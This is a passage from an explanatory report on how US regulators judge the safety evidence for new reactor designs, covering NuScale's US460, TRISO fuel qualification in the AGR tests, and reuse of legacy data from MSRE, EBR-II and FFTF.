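By then NuScale was preparing to sell a different design. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists had complained in 2020 that the approved design differed from the one the company planned to offer utilities, Utility Dive reported. The new version, the US460, produces 250 megawatts of heat per module, 56% more than the earlier 160. In a letter sent before NuScale applied, the NRC (2022) listed the oscillation analysis and the support of the steam generator tubes among the challenging issues for the review.

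The NRC (2025) approved the US460 in May 2025. According to Power Magazine, the staff's safety evaluation found that the design met all applicable safety requirements, which implies that the staff considered the 2020 questions answered for this design. The approval has less legal force than a certification because it binds the staff and the advisory committee in later reviews, but not the commissioners. No NuScale module has run, so predictions of how a complete steam generator will behave at full power still rest on smaller tests and calculations.

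### Water without boron

In 2020, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised another concern about NuScale, beyond the three exclusions. Boric acid dissolved in the reactor's water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction off. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind and builds up around the core, while the steam condenses on the cold walls and collects outside the riser as almost pure water.

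The core is safe as long as the pure water stays where it is. But if operators refill the vessel and restart circulation, the pure water could flow into the core, displace the boron and restart the chain reaction. The committee asked for a recovery strategy that would prevent this and for evidence that the emergency valves worked.

The NRC reports that, for the US460, NuScale cut additional holes and slots in the riser to promote mixing and added a system that supplies more boron during long periods of passive cooling. These hardware changes are better than an instruction to operators because they work before anyone has to diagnose the problem.

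### The tests against section 50.43(e)

NRC staff wrote in their 2002 assessment that the earlier version of the rule, in Part 52, essentially required the developer of a passive plant to run both separate-effects and integral tests. The rule's wording was less strict and allowed analysis or experience instead. Westinghouse built its test programme to satisfy the staff's reading rather than dispute it.

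The AP600 had strong evidence for the performance of its individual features, except that Westinghouse never tested the fourth venting stage separately. Westinghouse argued that the valves were generously sized and that the integral rigs included them. That stage later caused the main dispute over the AP1000, which a separate test with a wide vent pipe in the 1990s might have settled in advance. NuScale had evidence for most of its features but, in 2020, not enough for its steam generator tubes.

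The AP600 tests gave their most convincing evidence on interactions between features. In SPES-2, the core stayed covered even after a complete break of one of the two pipes that carry emergency water into the vessel. *NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing*, which summarizes the Japanese tests, reports no harmful interactions among the passive systems or between them and the plant's ordinary pumps. NuScale's boron problem is also an interaction, but an electrically heated rig can test only part of it. A rig can show where the condensed water goes, but its heater rods do not react to boron, so it cannot show whether the chain reaction would restart. That part of the safety case depends on calculation, and the new holes and boron supply make it less sensitive to errors.

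The tests produced enough data to check the computer codes for the AP600's reactor cooling and, after the extra entrainment tests, for the AP1000's. The rule also mentions equilibrium core conditions, and none of these rigs contained nuclear fuel. Westinghouse and NuScale could use existing measurements for those conditions, because their fuel is the same uranium oxide in metal tubes that the operating fleet has used for decades. A developer with a new fuel has to produce the irradiation data itself.

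## How is a new kind of fuel shown to be safe?

Fuel qualification means showing that fuel made to a written specification behaves as assumed in the safety case. The developer first specifies how to make the fuel and sets limits on its dimensions, densities and defects. It then irradiates samples in a test reactor at the planned temperature and to the planned burnup (the share of the original uranium atoms that have split). Finally, it heats irradiated samples to accident temperatures in a furnace, measures what escapes, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The irradiation results apply only to fuel that matches the specification, and the furnace results only to fuel with a similar history in the reactor.

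*Fuel Qualification for Advanced Reactors* (Drzewiecki, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) sets out the NRC's general framework for judging such work, known as NUREG-2246. According to Idaho National Laboratory's summary, the framework requires a specification of the fuel's materials and geometry, and enough data on its properties and irradiation behaviour to reduce the uncertainty "sufficiently". As in section 50.43(e), reviewers decide what is sufficient. The framework covers any fuel, and a contractor's report listed on the NRC's *Fuel Qualification* web page applies it to a uranium-zirconium alloy for sodium-cooled reactors.

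TRISO, the fuel that most developers of helium-cooled reactors intend to use, is the fullest recent example of fuel safety testing in the United States. The Department of Energy has been testing it at Idaho National Laboratory since 2006 in the Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme.

### Inside a TRISO particle

A TRISO particle is a little under a millimetre wide. Its central kernel is made of uranium oxycarbide, a mixture of uranium oxide and uranium carbide. A porous carbon layer called the buffer surrounds the kernel and gives fission gases room to collect. The buffer is coated with a layer of dense carbon, then a layer of silicon carbide about 0.035 millimetres thick, then a second layer of dense carbon. Manufacturers press thousands of particles into a carbon matrix to make cylinders called compacts, about an inch long, or pebbles about the size of a billiard ball.

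Silicon carbide is the main barrier to caesium and other metallic fission products. Like most ceramics, it is strong when squeezed and weak when stretched. The dense carbon layers shrink under irradiation and squeeze it, while the gas inside pushes outwards. In a thin spherical shell of radius r and thickness t, an internal pressure p produces a tension of

σ = p r / (2t)

For a silicon carbide layer of radius 0.35 millimetres, the tension is five times the gas pressure, so gas at 100 atmospheres would put the layer under 500 atmospheres of tension, minus whatever the carbon layers offset by squeezing it. A bigger kernel makes more gas and a thinner buffer leaves less room for it, so changing either affects the stress.

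Fission also frees oxygen from the uranium oxide, and the oxygen reacts with the buffer to form carbon monoxide, which adds to the pressure. The carbide in the kernel is meant to take up this oxygen. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* of an industry report on TRISO, the AGR designers aimed for about 30% carbide so that the fuel could reach a burnup of 20% without making too much carbon monoxide. Fuel in today's light-water reactors reaches about 5%.

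Idaho National Laboratory found that most silicon carbide failures in the first AGR experiment happened in two steps. The shrinking buffer tore the inner layer of dense carbon, and fission products, chiefly palladium, then corroded the silicon carbide behind the tear. Gas pressure was not the main cause of damage in the AGR tests.

A TRISO fuel particle can lose most of its caesium once its silicon carbide layer fails, but it still holds its krypton as long as one of its dense carbon layers is intact. Researchers count this separately from a full TRISO failure, in which all three dense layers fail and the krypton escapes too.

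Some fission products escape even from unbroken fuel particles. *Irradiation performance of AGR-1 high temperature reactor fuel* reports that the capsules in the first experiment released between 1% and 38% of their radioactive silver, although no particle had failed completely. The silver is mainly a hazard to maintenance workers, because it settles on cooler metal in the helium circuit. Strontium and europium also diffuse through intact coatings, but the surrounding matrix holds most of them.

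### Counting failures among hundreds of thousands of particles

In the AGR experiments, researchers stacked sealed capsules of fuel compacts in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and passed a mixture of helium and neon through each capsule. Neon conducts heat less well than helium, so adding neon made the fuel hotter. The gas also carried escaping krypton and xenon to detectors.

The detectors gave the ratio of the gas released to the gas produced by fission. For example, if a broken particle releases 1% of its krypton, and a capsule of 300,000 particles releases one part in a million of its krypton, about 30 particles are broken. Afterwards, technicians took compacts apart and soaked the particles in acid, which dissolves any uranium it can reach. They then burned off the outer carbon and soaked the particles again to find those with faulty silicon carbide.

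| Experiment | Dates in reactor | Particles | Burnup | Temperature (time average) | Full failures in reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR-1 | 2006–2009 | About 300,000 | 11.2–19.6% | 955–1136°C across compacts | 0 |
| AGR-2 | 2010–2013 | 114,000 | 9.3–12.2% across capsules | Up to 1360°C at the hottest point | 4 at most |
| AGR-5/6/7 | 2018–2020 | About 570,000 | 5.7–15.3% | 467–1432°C from coolest to hottest point | Hundreds, nearly all in one capsule |

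With no failures among 300,000 particles, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The industry report gives 1.1 in 100,000. In AGR-2, stray uranium in the compacts made the gas readings harder to interpret, and the researchers could not rule out as many as four failures. With four failures, the 3 in the rule becomes 9.15, the average number of failures at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer. Dividing 9.15 by 114,000 particles gives about 8 in 100,000, close to the reported 8.1. Silicon carbide failures were more common, at about one in 52,000 particles across the two experiments.

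A single fuel experiment can therefore establish a failure rate that a fleet of reactors would need centuries to establish for core damage, because each compact holds thousands of particles and each particle counts as a trial. But this assumes that the particles fail independently. Particles in one capsule share a temperature history, a gas supply and a manufacturer, so a single fault can cause multiple failures, as it did in the last experiment.

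AGR-3/4, which combined the third and fourth planned tests, was meant to measure how fission products move through fuel and graphite. Some particles in its compacts were designed to fail so that the researchers would know where the release came from. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the test was also meant to show how impurities in the gas affect the fuel. The measurements were useful later because AGR-5/6/7 released a similar amount of krypton per exposed kernel, Idaho National Laboratory reported.

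### The capsule that failed

AGR-5/6/7 was the formal qualification test. BWXT made its fuel on a pilot production line, whereas AGR-1's coatings and compacts were made in a laboratory. *AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 1 Investigation* (Demkowicz, 2022) reports that the fission gas leaving Capsule 1, which held 309,000 of the test's particles, rose sharply from 30 September 2019. Idaho National Laboratory estimated that 180 to 440 particles had failed by the end of that operating cycle. Nobody knows how many failed later, because the capsule's gas lines had been clogging and cracking. Even 180 failures is a rate of 58 per 100,000, over fifty times the limit from AGR-1. The laboratory's own fuel calculations gave no failures for this capsule.

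When technicians dismantled the capsule, they found strips of foreign material on the graphite block that held the fuel. The strips lined up with the thermocouples (temperature sensors) rather than the compacts, and they contained nickel, chromium and magnesium oxide, which are thermocouple materials. Nickel attacks silicon carbide and had already damaged a few particles in AGR-2, so the test rules restricted nickel near the fuel wherever the temperature would exceed 1050°C. Calculations before the test had predicted that the nickel thermocouples in Capsule 1 would stay below that limit.

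But a design error had left the spacers on the graphite block too short, so the block could slide off centre. A shift of a thousandth of an inch would have raised the temperature at the thermocouples by about 50°C, and later modelling suggests the shift was two to four times larger. Twelve days before the surge in gas, the operators had also added neon because the fuel seemed cooler than planned.

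The evidence for nickel is good, and Cai (2023) also judged it the likely cause. It is therefore reasonable to exclude the capsule from the fuel's failure rate, although doing so also makes the fuel look better. A power reactor would not have thermocouples a few millimetres from its fuel, but many heat-resistant alloys contain nickel, so its designer still has to show that no nickel can reach the particles.

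The programme lost more than half its qualification particles in the accident, including all those irradiated at average temperatures between about 920 and 1120°C. AGR-1 had covered much of that range, but with an older matrix recipe.

Capsules 2, 4 and 5 held 206,500 particles in total, and the laboratory's preliminary estimate was that one to four of them failed. Four failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 4.4 in 100,000, between the AGR-1 and AGR-2 figures. Capsule 3, which the laboratory deliberately ran hotter to find the fuel's safety margin, had at most 15 failures among 54,400 particles, or 28 in 100,000. These counts are uncertain because gas from the damaged capsule leaked into the others.

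### Heating irradiated fuel to 1800°C

If a helium-cooled reactor loses its coolant, decay heat has to escape through the graphite and the vessel wall. Designers of small gas reactors usually limit the core's power and width so that the fuel stays below about 1600°C without any pumps. Researchers therefore test irradiated fuel compacts by holding them at that temperature in helium, typically for 300 hours. They heat others to 1800°C to see how quickly performance gets worse.

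*AGR-5/6/7 Compact Destructive Exams and Safety Testing 2024* (Stempien, 2024) compared the three sets of fuel. The table gives failures per 100,000 particles, with the 95% upper limit in brackets.

| Fuel | Silicon carbide, 1600°C | Full failure, 1600°C | Silicon carbide, 1800°C | Full failure, 1800°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR-1 | 9 (24) | 0 (9) | 140 (200) | 12 (39) |
| AGR-2 | 0 (24) | 0 (24) | 10 (50) | 10 (50) |
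| AGR-5/6/7, preliminary | 21 (39) | 3 (14) | 35 (110) | 53 (140) |

The furnace tests give looser limits on the failure rate than the reactor tests do, mainly because a furnace holds few compacts. No AGR-1 particle failed completely at 1600°C, but only about 33,000 were tested, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 9 in 100,000. The AGR-5/6/7 figures at 1800°C come from only two compacts, both of which had failures.

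The AGR-5/6/7 figures also leave out one compact, which released about as much krypton as six or seven broken particles would contain. Stempien attributed the release to rough handling before the test, because the failures appeared while the furnace was still warming up and the suspect particles had mechanical damage. That explanation is plausible, but counting this compact's eight or so failures would have made the observed rate of full failure at 1600°C several times higher.

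Fuel that had run hottest in the reactor did slightly worse in later heating tests. *Preliminary Results from Post-Irradiation Heating Tests* (Stempien, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports one apparent silicon carbide failure, after more than 200 hours at 1600°C, in a compact that had averaged 1361°C in the reactor, and none in three compacts irradiated at under 920°C. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025), in *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts*, found no failures in three compacts at 1600°C, and three failures, one of them complete, in a single compact at 1800°C.

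### What the NRC accepted in 2020

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, collected the AGR-1 and AGR-2 results in a report and sent it to the NRC in May 2019, so that any developer could cite the data without repeating the review. The NRC approved it on 11 August 2020, in a letter printed at the front of EPRI's *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2020). The review did not cover AGR-5/6/7, which had just left the reactor.

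A developer may use the measured failure rates if its particles' coating thicknesses, densities and other properties fall within the ranges INL tested. The NRC's approval covers the particles but not the compact or pebble around them. The burnup and the proportion of carbide must stay close to those in the tests. A developer with a different kernel size must compare the stress in its silicon carbide with the stress in the tested particles.

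A developer would also have to justify operating limits that combine burnup and temperature in ways that were not tested. The highest burnup in the data, 19.6%, came from AGR-1, and the highest temperature, 1360°C, came from AGR-2, whose capsules averaged no more than 12.2% burnup. A reactor that reached 19% burnup at 1350°C would be within the range for each quantity but outside any tested combination.

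The last condition covers short-lived fission products that are not gases. These decayed before anyone could examine the fuel, so the experiments did not measure them directly. One example is iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days and is a common concern in reactor accidents. A developer has to account for such products in other ways.

NRC staff were more cautious about the furnace data. Applicants can use the failure rates directly up to roughly 1600°C, but above that they have to show that the tests match the accident they are analysing. The approval generally doesn't cover rapid changes in power. The staff also noted that existing fuel codes did not model the main cause of silicon carbide failure in these tests. The data therefore support a failure rate for a large population of similar particles, but cannot be used to calculate whether a particular particle will fail. The NRC's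 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the EPRI report a "valuable starting point".

### Coatings in place of a containment building

The NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* explains that a light-water reactor needs a strong containment building because steam from a broken pipe can carry radioactive material. Helium doesn't flash to steam, and it carries little radioactivity if the fuel is intact. Developers of gas-cooled reactors therefore want to rely on the coatings, the matrix, the graphite and the helium circuit to contain radioactive material, with an ordinary building that can vent pressure.

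The NRC calls such a set of barriers a functional containment if together they effectively limit the release of radioactive material. The Commission said in 1993 that it was open to the idea, but in 2003 it declined to decide whether a plant could do without a pressure-retaining building, because it had too little information. NRC staff proposed a method in *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018), and the Commission approved it that December.

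Under this method, the designer groups possible events by how often they are expected to happen and applies a dose limit to each group, with stricter limits for more frequent events. They then work out how much radioactive material each barrier must hold back in each event. The building counts as part of the containment only in events where the other barriers are not enough.

Suppose an accident heats a whole core to 1600°C. The EPRI report puts the silicon carbide failure rate at that temperature below 17 in 100,000, so assume that those particles lose all their caesium. If the graphite then holds back nine-tenths of it and the building half of the rest, the fraction of the core's caesium that gets out is

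0.00017 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0000085

or less than one part in 100,000. Without credit for the building, it would be about two parts in 100,000. At Chernobyl, roughly a third of the caesium escaped.

This argument depends heavily on the fuel. If the real failure rate were a hundred times higher, the release would be too, and a leak-tight building would be the only barrier whose performance did not depend on how well the particles were made. The graphite and the helium circuit would still retain some of the caesium, but a fire or a large steam leak could damage them along with the coatings. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the staff's method in 2018 but warned that setting a criterion for each component would not be easy.

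### Factory defects, air and water, and untested conditions

Critics can fairly ask whether a factory will make billions of particles as good as those tested. According to Demkowicz, about 5 particles in 100,000 in BWXT's denser compacts for AGR-5/6/7 had an exposed kernel before irradiation began, so Capsule 1 would have started with around 17 of them. That rate is higher than AGR-1's upper limit for failures in the reactor, so manufacturing defects may release as much radioactive material into the helium as failures during irradiation do.

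Manufacturers can check this by sampling. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5 particles in 100,000 are defective, they would have to take apart 60,000 particles, or about 20 compacts, without finding a defective one. If they found any, they would need a larger sample. NRC staff accepted that the particles' measured properties matter more than the manufacturing process, because AGR-1 and AGR-2 fuel performed similarly even though they were made with different equipment. One property, the size and shape of the silicon carbide grains, still has no numerical limit, and inspectors judge it by comparing the grains with a reference picture. Large or column-shaped grains let fission products escape more easily.

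The evidence on air and water has a more serious gap. The furnace tests above all used helium, but a broken pipe could let in air, and a leaking steam generator could let in water, as the bearings did at Fort St. Vrain. Oxygen and steam both attack carbon. Designers say the vessel and its connections can be built to limit how much gets in, and that the silicon carbide should survive the loss of some of the carbon around it. As of July 2024, Idaho National Laboratory had yet to heat irradiated compacts in air and moisture. Until it does, developers have less evidence for relying on the coatings in such an accident than in one where the fuel stays in helium.

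Developers also want to use the particles outside the conditions that AGR tested. Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor cooled by molten salt, has checked its fuel code against AGR-2, but this supports the code only within the range of conditions AGR-2 covered. A planned microreactor at the University of Illinois would hold its particles in a ceramic pellet instead of a carbon compact. The NRC describes its fuel plan as relying on the AGR data for the particles, so the pellet needs separate evidence.

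### TRISO manufacture and use since 2025

BWXT has since moved from test samples to fuel for a complete reactor. Idaho Business Review's *TRISO nuclear fuel arrives at INL for microreactor project* (2025) reported that the TRISO fuel for Project Pele, a transportable military reactor, had reached Idaho National Laboratory. BWXT is building the reactor in Lynchburg, Virginia, and testing could begin in 2027. Some small test reactors first ran on TRISO fuel in 2026.

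## Can data from reactors of the 1960s to 1980s be used today?

TRISO developers could wait for new irradiation results because a suitable test reactor was still running in Idaho. Developers of sodium-cooled and molten salt reactors depend much more on old results. Most American data on how such reactors behave as whole plants come from three government reactors that closed between 1969 and 1994: the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) at Oak Ridge, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, and the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) at Hanford in Washington State. To repeat their experiments, a developer would first have to build another reactor. Section 50.43(e) allows experience as evidence, so the old records can count if the NRC trusts the measurements and the new plant resembles the old one closely enough.

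### What the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment left open

The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) ran from 1965 to 1969 and produced up to about 8 megawatts of heat. Its fuel was uranium dissolved in a mixture of molten fluoride salts, which a pump circulated through a graphite core. The reactor was at around 650°C for more than 20,000 hours.

Operators of the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) learned how a liquid-fuelled reactor responds to disturbances. During one experiment a control rod stuck in its withdrawn position. The power rose, then fell without anyone intervening, because the salt expanded as it heated, which pushed some of the fuel out of the core and weakened the chain reaction. The MSRE also had minor problems typical of a first plant. Gas that the pump drew into the salt made the power jump by 5–10% for a few seconds, about ten times an hour. The waste-gas system kept plugging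 until workers fitted a larger filter, and a control rod failed a shutdown test because it snagged on its guide tube.

The most serious problem was damage to Hastelloy N, the nickel alloy that Oak Ridge had made for the salt circuit. When technicians stretched samples that had been in the reactor, cracks opened between the metal's grains on the surfaces that had touched the salt. Tellurium, a fission product, had caused this by spreading inwards along the grain boundaries. Radiation had also made the alloy more brittle. The cracks were shallow after four years, but they would be unacceptable in thin-walled parts that have to last for decades.

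McCoy reported on research into both problems between 1974 and 1976. Adding 1–2% niobium gave the alloy good resistance to both. Controlling how strongly the salt oxidizes metal could also prevent tellurium cracking, even in the original alloy. The MSRE had closed by then, so Oak Ridge could not test either remedy in it.

Some developers now plan to use a different metal, 316H stainless steel. Steels of that family completely resisted tellurium cracking in Oak Ridge's laboratory tests, which is encouraging, but those tests did not reproduce decades of service in a reactor. Half a century later, Reyes, Khan and colleagues (2025) were still investigating how tellurium affects 316H.

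### Why EBR-II shut itself down

Argonne National Laboratory ran EBR-II, a reactor that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core, pumps and main heat exchanger sat in a large tank of sodium, and its fuel was a metal alloy instead of the usual ceramic oxide. According to *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997), EBR-II operated for 30 years, longer than any other power plant cooled by liquid metal.

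On 3 April 1986 the operators of the EBR-II reactor ran two tests from full power. In the first they bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to a loss of flow and switched off the coolant pumps. In the second they left the pumps running but stopped the secondary sodium loop, which carries heat from the tank to the steam generators. Both times the chain reaction died away without control rods or operator action, and the plant was not damaged, according to *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987).

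When such a reactor loses cooling, thermal expansion of the core and its supports weakens the chain reaction. But as the power drops, the fuel cools, which strengthens the reaction again. The reactor shuts down only if the effect of expansion can outweigh the effect of fuel cooling at a temperature the fuel can withstand.

Physicists measure reactivity in dollars, one dollar being the amount at which a reactor becomes prompt critical. In EBR-II, going from full power to zero added 0.30 dollars. Each degree by which the sodium entering the core warmed up took away about 0.0072 dollars. In the loss-of-heat-sink test, the incoming sodium therefore had to warm by

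0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

to shut the reactor down. The sodium leaving the core actually got cooler, because the power fell faster than the incoming sodium warmed. The operators had left the normal automatic shutdowns switched on for this test, and none of them had any reason to trip.

A loss of flow is harsher because slower sodium picks up more heat on its way through the core. At least 85% of the 0.30 dollars depended on the ratio of power to flow, which determines how much the sodium warms. The remaining 15% or less depended on power alone. Once the power is close to zero, that second part has added at most 0.045 dollars. To cancel it, the ratio of power to flow has to settle above its normal value by

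0.045 / 0.255 ≈ 18%

so the sodium ends up warming by only about 18% more than usual. If the two parts were equal, the warming would have to double. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter than the sodium around it, so it adds more reactivity when it cools. Planchon and colleagues therefore expected oxide cores to respond much less favourably.

This calculation gives the temperature at which the reactor settles. The peak comes earlier and depends on how quickly the pumps stop. Allowing for uncertainty, Argonne predicted that if the pumps stopped at full power, the hottest cladding could reach 604°C if they took 600 seconds to stop, 672°C if 300 seconds, and 802°C if 95 seconds, as in a power blackout. The usual limit for this sort of disturbance was 715°C, so Argonne needed evidence that its fuel could briefly survive higher temperatures. It heated fuel in furnaces, then ran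 one assembly hot in the reactor until a pin leaked. The leak released only fission gas and did no further harm.

Argonne worked up to the final tests gradually. It ran 19 loss-of-flow tests without the normal automatic shutdown, starting with six at one-sixth of full power in May 1985, and compared predictions with measurements after each test. In the full-power tests, the sodium temperatures in a specially instrumented assembly agreed well with the predictions.

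The success also depended on arrangements that a new plant may not share. Argonne had upgraded the pump drives so that the spinning motor-generators kept the pumps turning for about 95 seconds. It calculated that a sudden pump stop at high power would have required an automatic shutdown to keep temperatures within limits, and a special one stayed armed throughout. The engineers also cut power to the control-rod motors, because a rod that withdrew during the test could have overwhelmed the natural feedback. In the blackout test, a battery-powered pump kept a little sodium moving. Wootan, Omberg and colleagues (2017) report in *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* that the sodium would have been about 28°C hotter without it. An applicant who relies on this test therefore needs pumps that slow down as gradually, and separate evidence about rod withdrawal.

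### A larger reactor with a different fuel

FFTF made 400 megawatts of heat and used mixed uranium and plutonium oxide fuel. The NRC reviewed its safety report before startup and required tests of natural circulation, which the operators ran in 1980. The larger test programme followed in 1986.

The tests began with 198 steady states, in which operators set the power, the sodium flow and the temperature of the incoming sodium in different combinations. They measured each change in reactivity by how far they had to move a calibrated control rod to cancel it. When they raised power and flow together, for example, the sodium temperatures stayed the same, so nearly all the change in reactivity came from the fuel. Separating effects that act together in an accident let analysts check each part of a code on its own.

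Because oxide fuel adds so much reactivity when it cools, FFTF's designers placed nine gas expansion modules around the edge of the core to help offset it. Each was a hollow tube, closed at the top and open at the bottom, with gas trapped inside. While the pumps ran, their pressure compressed the gas and held sodium in the tube beside the core. When the pumps stopped, the gas expanded and pushed the sodium down, so neutrons escaped that the sodium would have scattered back into the core.

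FFTF's operators then ran 13 loss-of-flow tests without automatic shutdown, from up to half power. In the most severe test, the sodium's peak temperature was about 85°C higher than at the start, still hundreds of degrees below boiling. They never ran such a test from full power.

An old feedback measurement may apply only to a particular fuel shape at a particular point in the fuel's life. In 1987 the operators replaced some of the fuel with a longer-lived design whose pellets had flat ends instead of dished ones. After the first startup, the feedback from fuel temperature fell by about 19%. Wootan and colleagues suggest that the flat pellets at first pushed the fuel column longer as they heated, and that the jolt of the first shutdown changed this.

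Data from these reactors, like data from scaled rigs, are usually applied to new designs through computer codes. Argonne still uses the FFTF results in this way. *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* (Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev, 2025) checks the laboratory's current safety analysis code against them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also organized an exercise in which analysts model one of the half-power tests.

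### Old measurements under modern quality rules

An applicant can't simply copy a temperature from a 1970s report into a safety case, because Appendix B of 10 CFR Part 50 requires a quality assurance programme for work that affects a plant's safety functions. In practice, somebody must be able to show who took a measurement, by what procedure, with what instrument, and when that instrument was last calibrated. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' NQA-1 standard sets out these requirements in detail, and the NRC accepts the 2008 edition with its 2009 addenda as a way of meeting Appendix B.

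The MSRE closed before either document existed. Much of the later work on sodium-cooled reactors was government research that did not need an NRC licence, and its quality rules varied. A reading without a calibration record may be accurate, but a reviewer cannot tell how large its error might be. An applicant needs an estimate of that error to calculate a safety margin.

The NRC faced the same problem in its work on nuclear waste. Its rules required the study of a waste repository site to meet Appendix B "as applicable", but scientists had already collected some of the data. In February 1988 the agency published NUREG-1298, *Qualification of Existing Data for High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, which gives four methods for qualifying such data. NQA-1 now includes the same four methods in an optional appendix.

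Suppose a laboratory measured how much a fuel pin swelled in 1985, outside any Appendix B programme. One method is to show that the laboratory's rules at the time were equivalent in effect to Appendix B, for example by producing its procedures and calibration logs. Corroboration means comparing the result with other data on the same property, such as swelling that another laboratory measured in similar pins. Confirmatory testing means measuring again under a modern programme, with the same technique or a different one, on the same or similar material. In a peer review, experts examine the method and the records and judge whether the result deserves confidence.

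Applicants can combine these methods. Reviewers also consider who collected the data, whether other projects have relied on them, and how much the safety case depends on the data.

### Argonne's metallic-fuel database

The best-documented attempt to reuse old reactor data is Argonne's work on its metal fuel records. Most of these records come from its Integral Fast Reactor programme, which tested uranium-zirconium fuel, with and without plutonium, between 1984 and 1994. Yacout and Billone (2017), in *Pre-Licensing Evaluation of Legacy SFR Metallic Fuel Data*, sorted the records by the rules that had governed them. Records of how engineers designed, built and irradiated each experiment in EBR-II were in good order because the reactor's guide for experimenters directed them to follow NQA-1. Records of the later fuel examinations, which are the most valuable for licensing, were not made under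 a clear NQA-1 programme.

The first pins reached Argonne's hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in August 1985, but the group's quality plan dates from October 1986. The operations manual in force when the pins arrived was from 1972, and as of 2017 nobody had found a copy. Argonne compared the data books kept for each pin with the procedures in the 1989 manual and concluded that practice had hardly changed. This is a reasonable inference, since the staff had settled most procedures before the programme began, but the comparison would not reveal an instrument that was out of adjustment in 1985.

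Yacout and Billone planned to try equivalence first, then peer review, then corroboration. They thought confirmatory testing was very unlikely because the United States lacked facilities for testing sodium-cooled reactors, and Argonne later deleted that method from its plan. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Regarding the Argonne National Laboratory Quality Assurance Program Plan* (2020) accepted the deletion, concluding that the other three methods gave adequate confidence and that the plan satisfied Appendix B. That approval covers Argonne's procedure for judging data, but not whether any particular measurement is good or whether the data are enough for a particular reactor.

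*Advances in Metallic Fuel Database Development and Data Qualification* (Mo, Oaks and colleagues, 2024) reports that Argonne eventually chose peer review as its method for qualifying the data. Specialists gather the original record and everything that explains it, note errors and missing values, estimate the data's accuracy, and recommend whether to qualify the data and for what range of use. An NRC audit found that Argonne had applied appropriate controls.

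Preparing the old data for use is slow because the raw records can be hard to read. Some charts of fuel pin diameter have hand-drawn scales, no stated accuracy, and no mark showing which end of the pin is the top. Argonne has had to write a guide to each type of measurement from old instrument manuals and calibration records.

Peer review is probably the most practical choice, but the people who best understand a 1985 chart may have helped to make it, and there are fewer of them each year. Argonne reduces this problem by sending its draft guides to an outside reviewer and some finished data packages to a third party.

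Most test assemblies in EBR-II also had no instruments of their own, so the temperature and flow that the database gives for a pin are calculated from the reactor's logs. Yacout (2020) reported that Argonne had rebuilt the inputs to these calculations from the records and was comparing the new results with the old ones. If a calculated temperature is wrong, even a careful measurement of the pin will lead to a wrong conclusion about how that fuel behaves when it is hot.

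### How developers have used the data

General Electric relied on the metal-fuel data when it submitted its PRISM reactor design to the NRC in 1986, as did Toshiba for its small 4S reactor in 2007 and 2008. Neither reactor received a licence. The NRC told General Electric that it needed a fuel database covering both normal operation and transients.

In January 2023, TerraPower asked the NRC to agree that its manufacturing limits, its use of legacy data and its planned new tests were together adequate to qualify the fuel for its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor. The agency's response is in the NRC's *Verification for Publication of TerraPower Topical Report, NAT-2806, Revision 0* (2025). In November 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of the construction permit application for the first Natrium plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower can still fill gaps in its test data while it builds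 the plant.

Kemmerer's planned output is 840 megawatts of heat, more than 13 times EBR-II's and about twice FFTF's. EBR-II is closer to Kemmerer in its metal fuel and FFTF is closer in size, but neither reactor matches it in both respects. Planchon and colleagues calculated that larger metal-fuelled cores would respond the same way as EBR-II. The calculation is plausible, but a larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its sides, and nobody has tested a metal core of that size by stopping its pumps.

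Molten salt developers have less data to use, since they can cite only one substantial American reactor, the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE). Abilene Christian University in Texas, which received an NRC construction permit in 2024 for a one-megawatt research reactor, based its design on the MSRE. It kept the fluoride salt and graphite core but chose a different metal, 316H steel, so the MSRE's data on the chain reaction are more useful to it than the data on the metal.

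### Gaps that qualification cannot close

Qualification establishes how far to trust a measurement, but the measurement still describes only what was tested. The metal fuel in EBR-II during the 1986 tests was mostly a uranium-fissium alloy, which contains metals added to imitate those left after reprocessing. Yacout and Billone say that this alloy is of no interest for future reactors. The 1986 tests remain good evidence of how expansion shuts down a small core, but Argonne's furnace data on that fuel cannot show what temperature a uranium-zirconium pin would survive.

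The fuel pins also differed in length. FFTF irradiated metal-fuelled pins about a metre long, but in only a few experiments, and EBR-II's pins were shorter. A developer who wants long pins therefore has to rely on the smaller FFTF data set. Chloride-salt designs have even less usable data, because the MSRE's corrosion results apply to fluorides.

Some records are lost. If a chart has no scale and no one can reconstruct it, reviewers have to reject the chart or assume a large error, which reduces the safety margin. Repeating the measurement might work if the laboratory kept the pin. For a condition that nobody tested, such as thirty years of tellurium attack on a steel heat exchanger, there are no old data to qualify, so the developer has to run new experiments or limit how long the part stays in service.

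## What if the safety system is software that cannot be fully tested?

A reactor's protection system monitors sensors and, if they show that something has gone wrong, drops the control rods or starts emergency cooling. Older plants use analogue electronics and relays for this, while new designs use computers or programmable chips.

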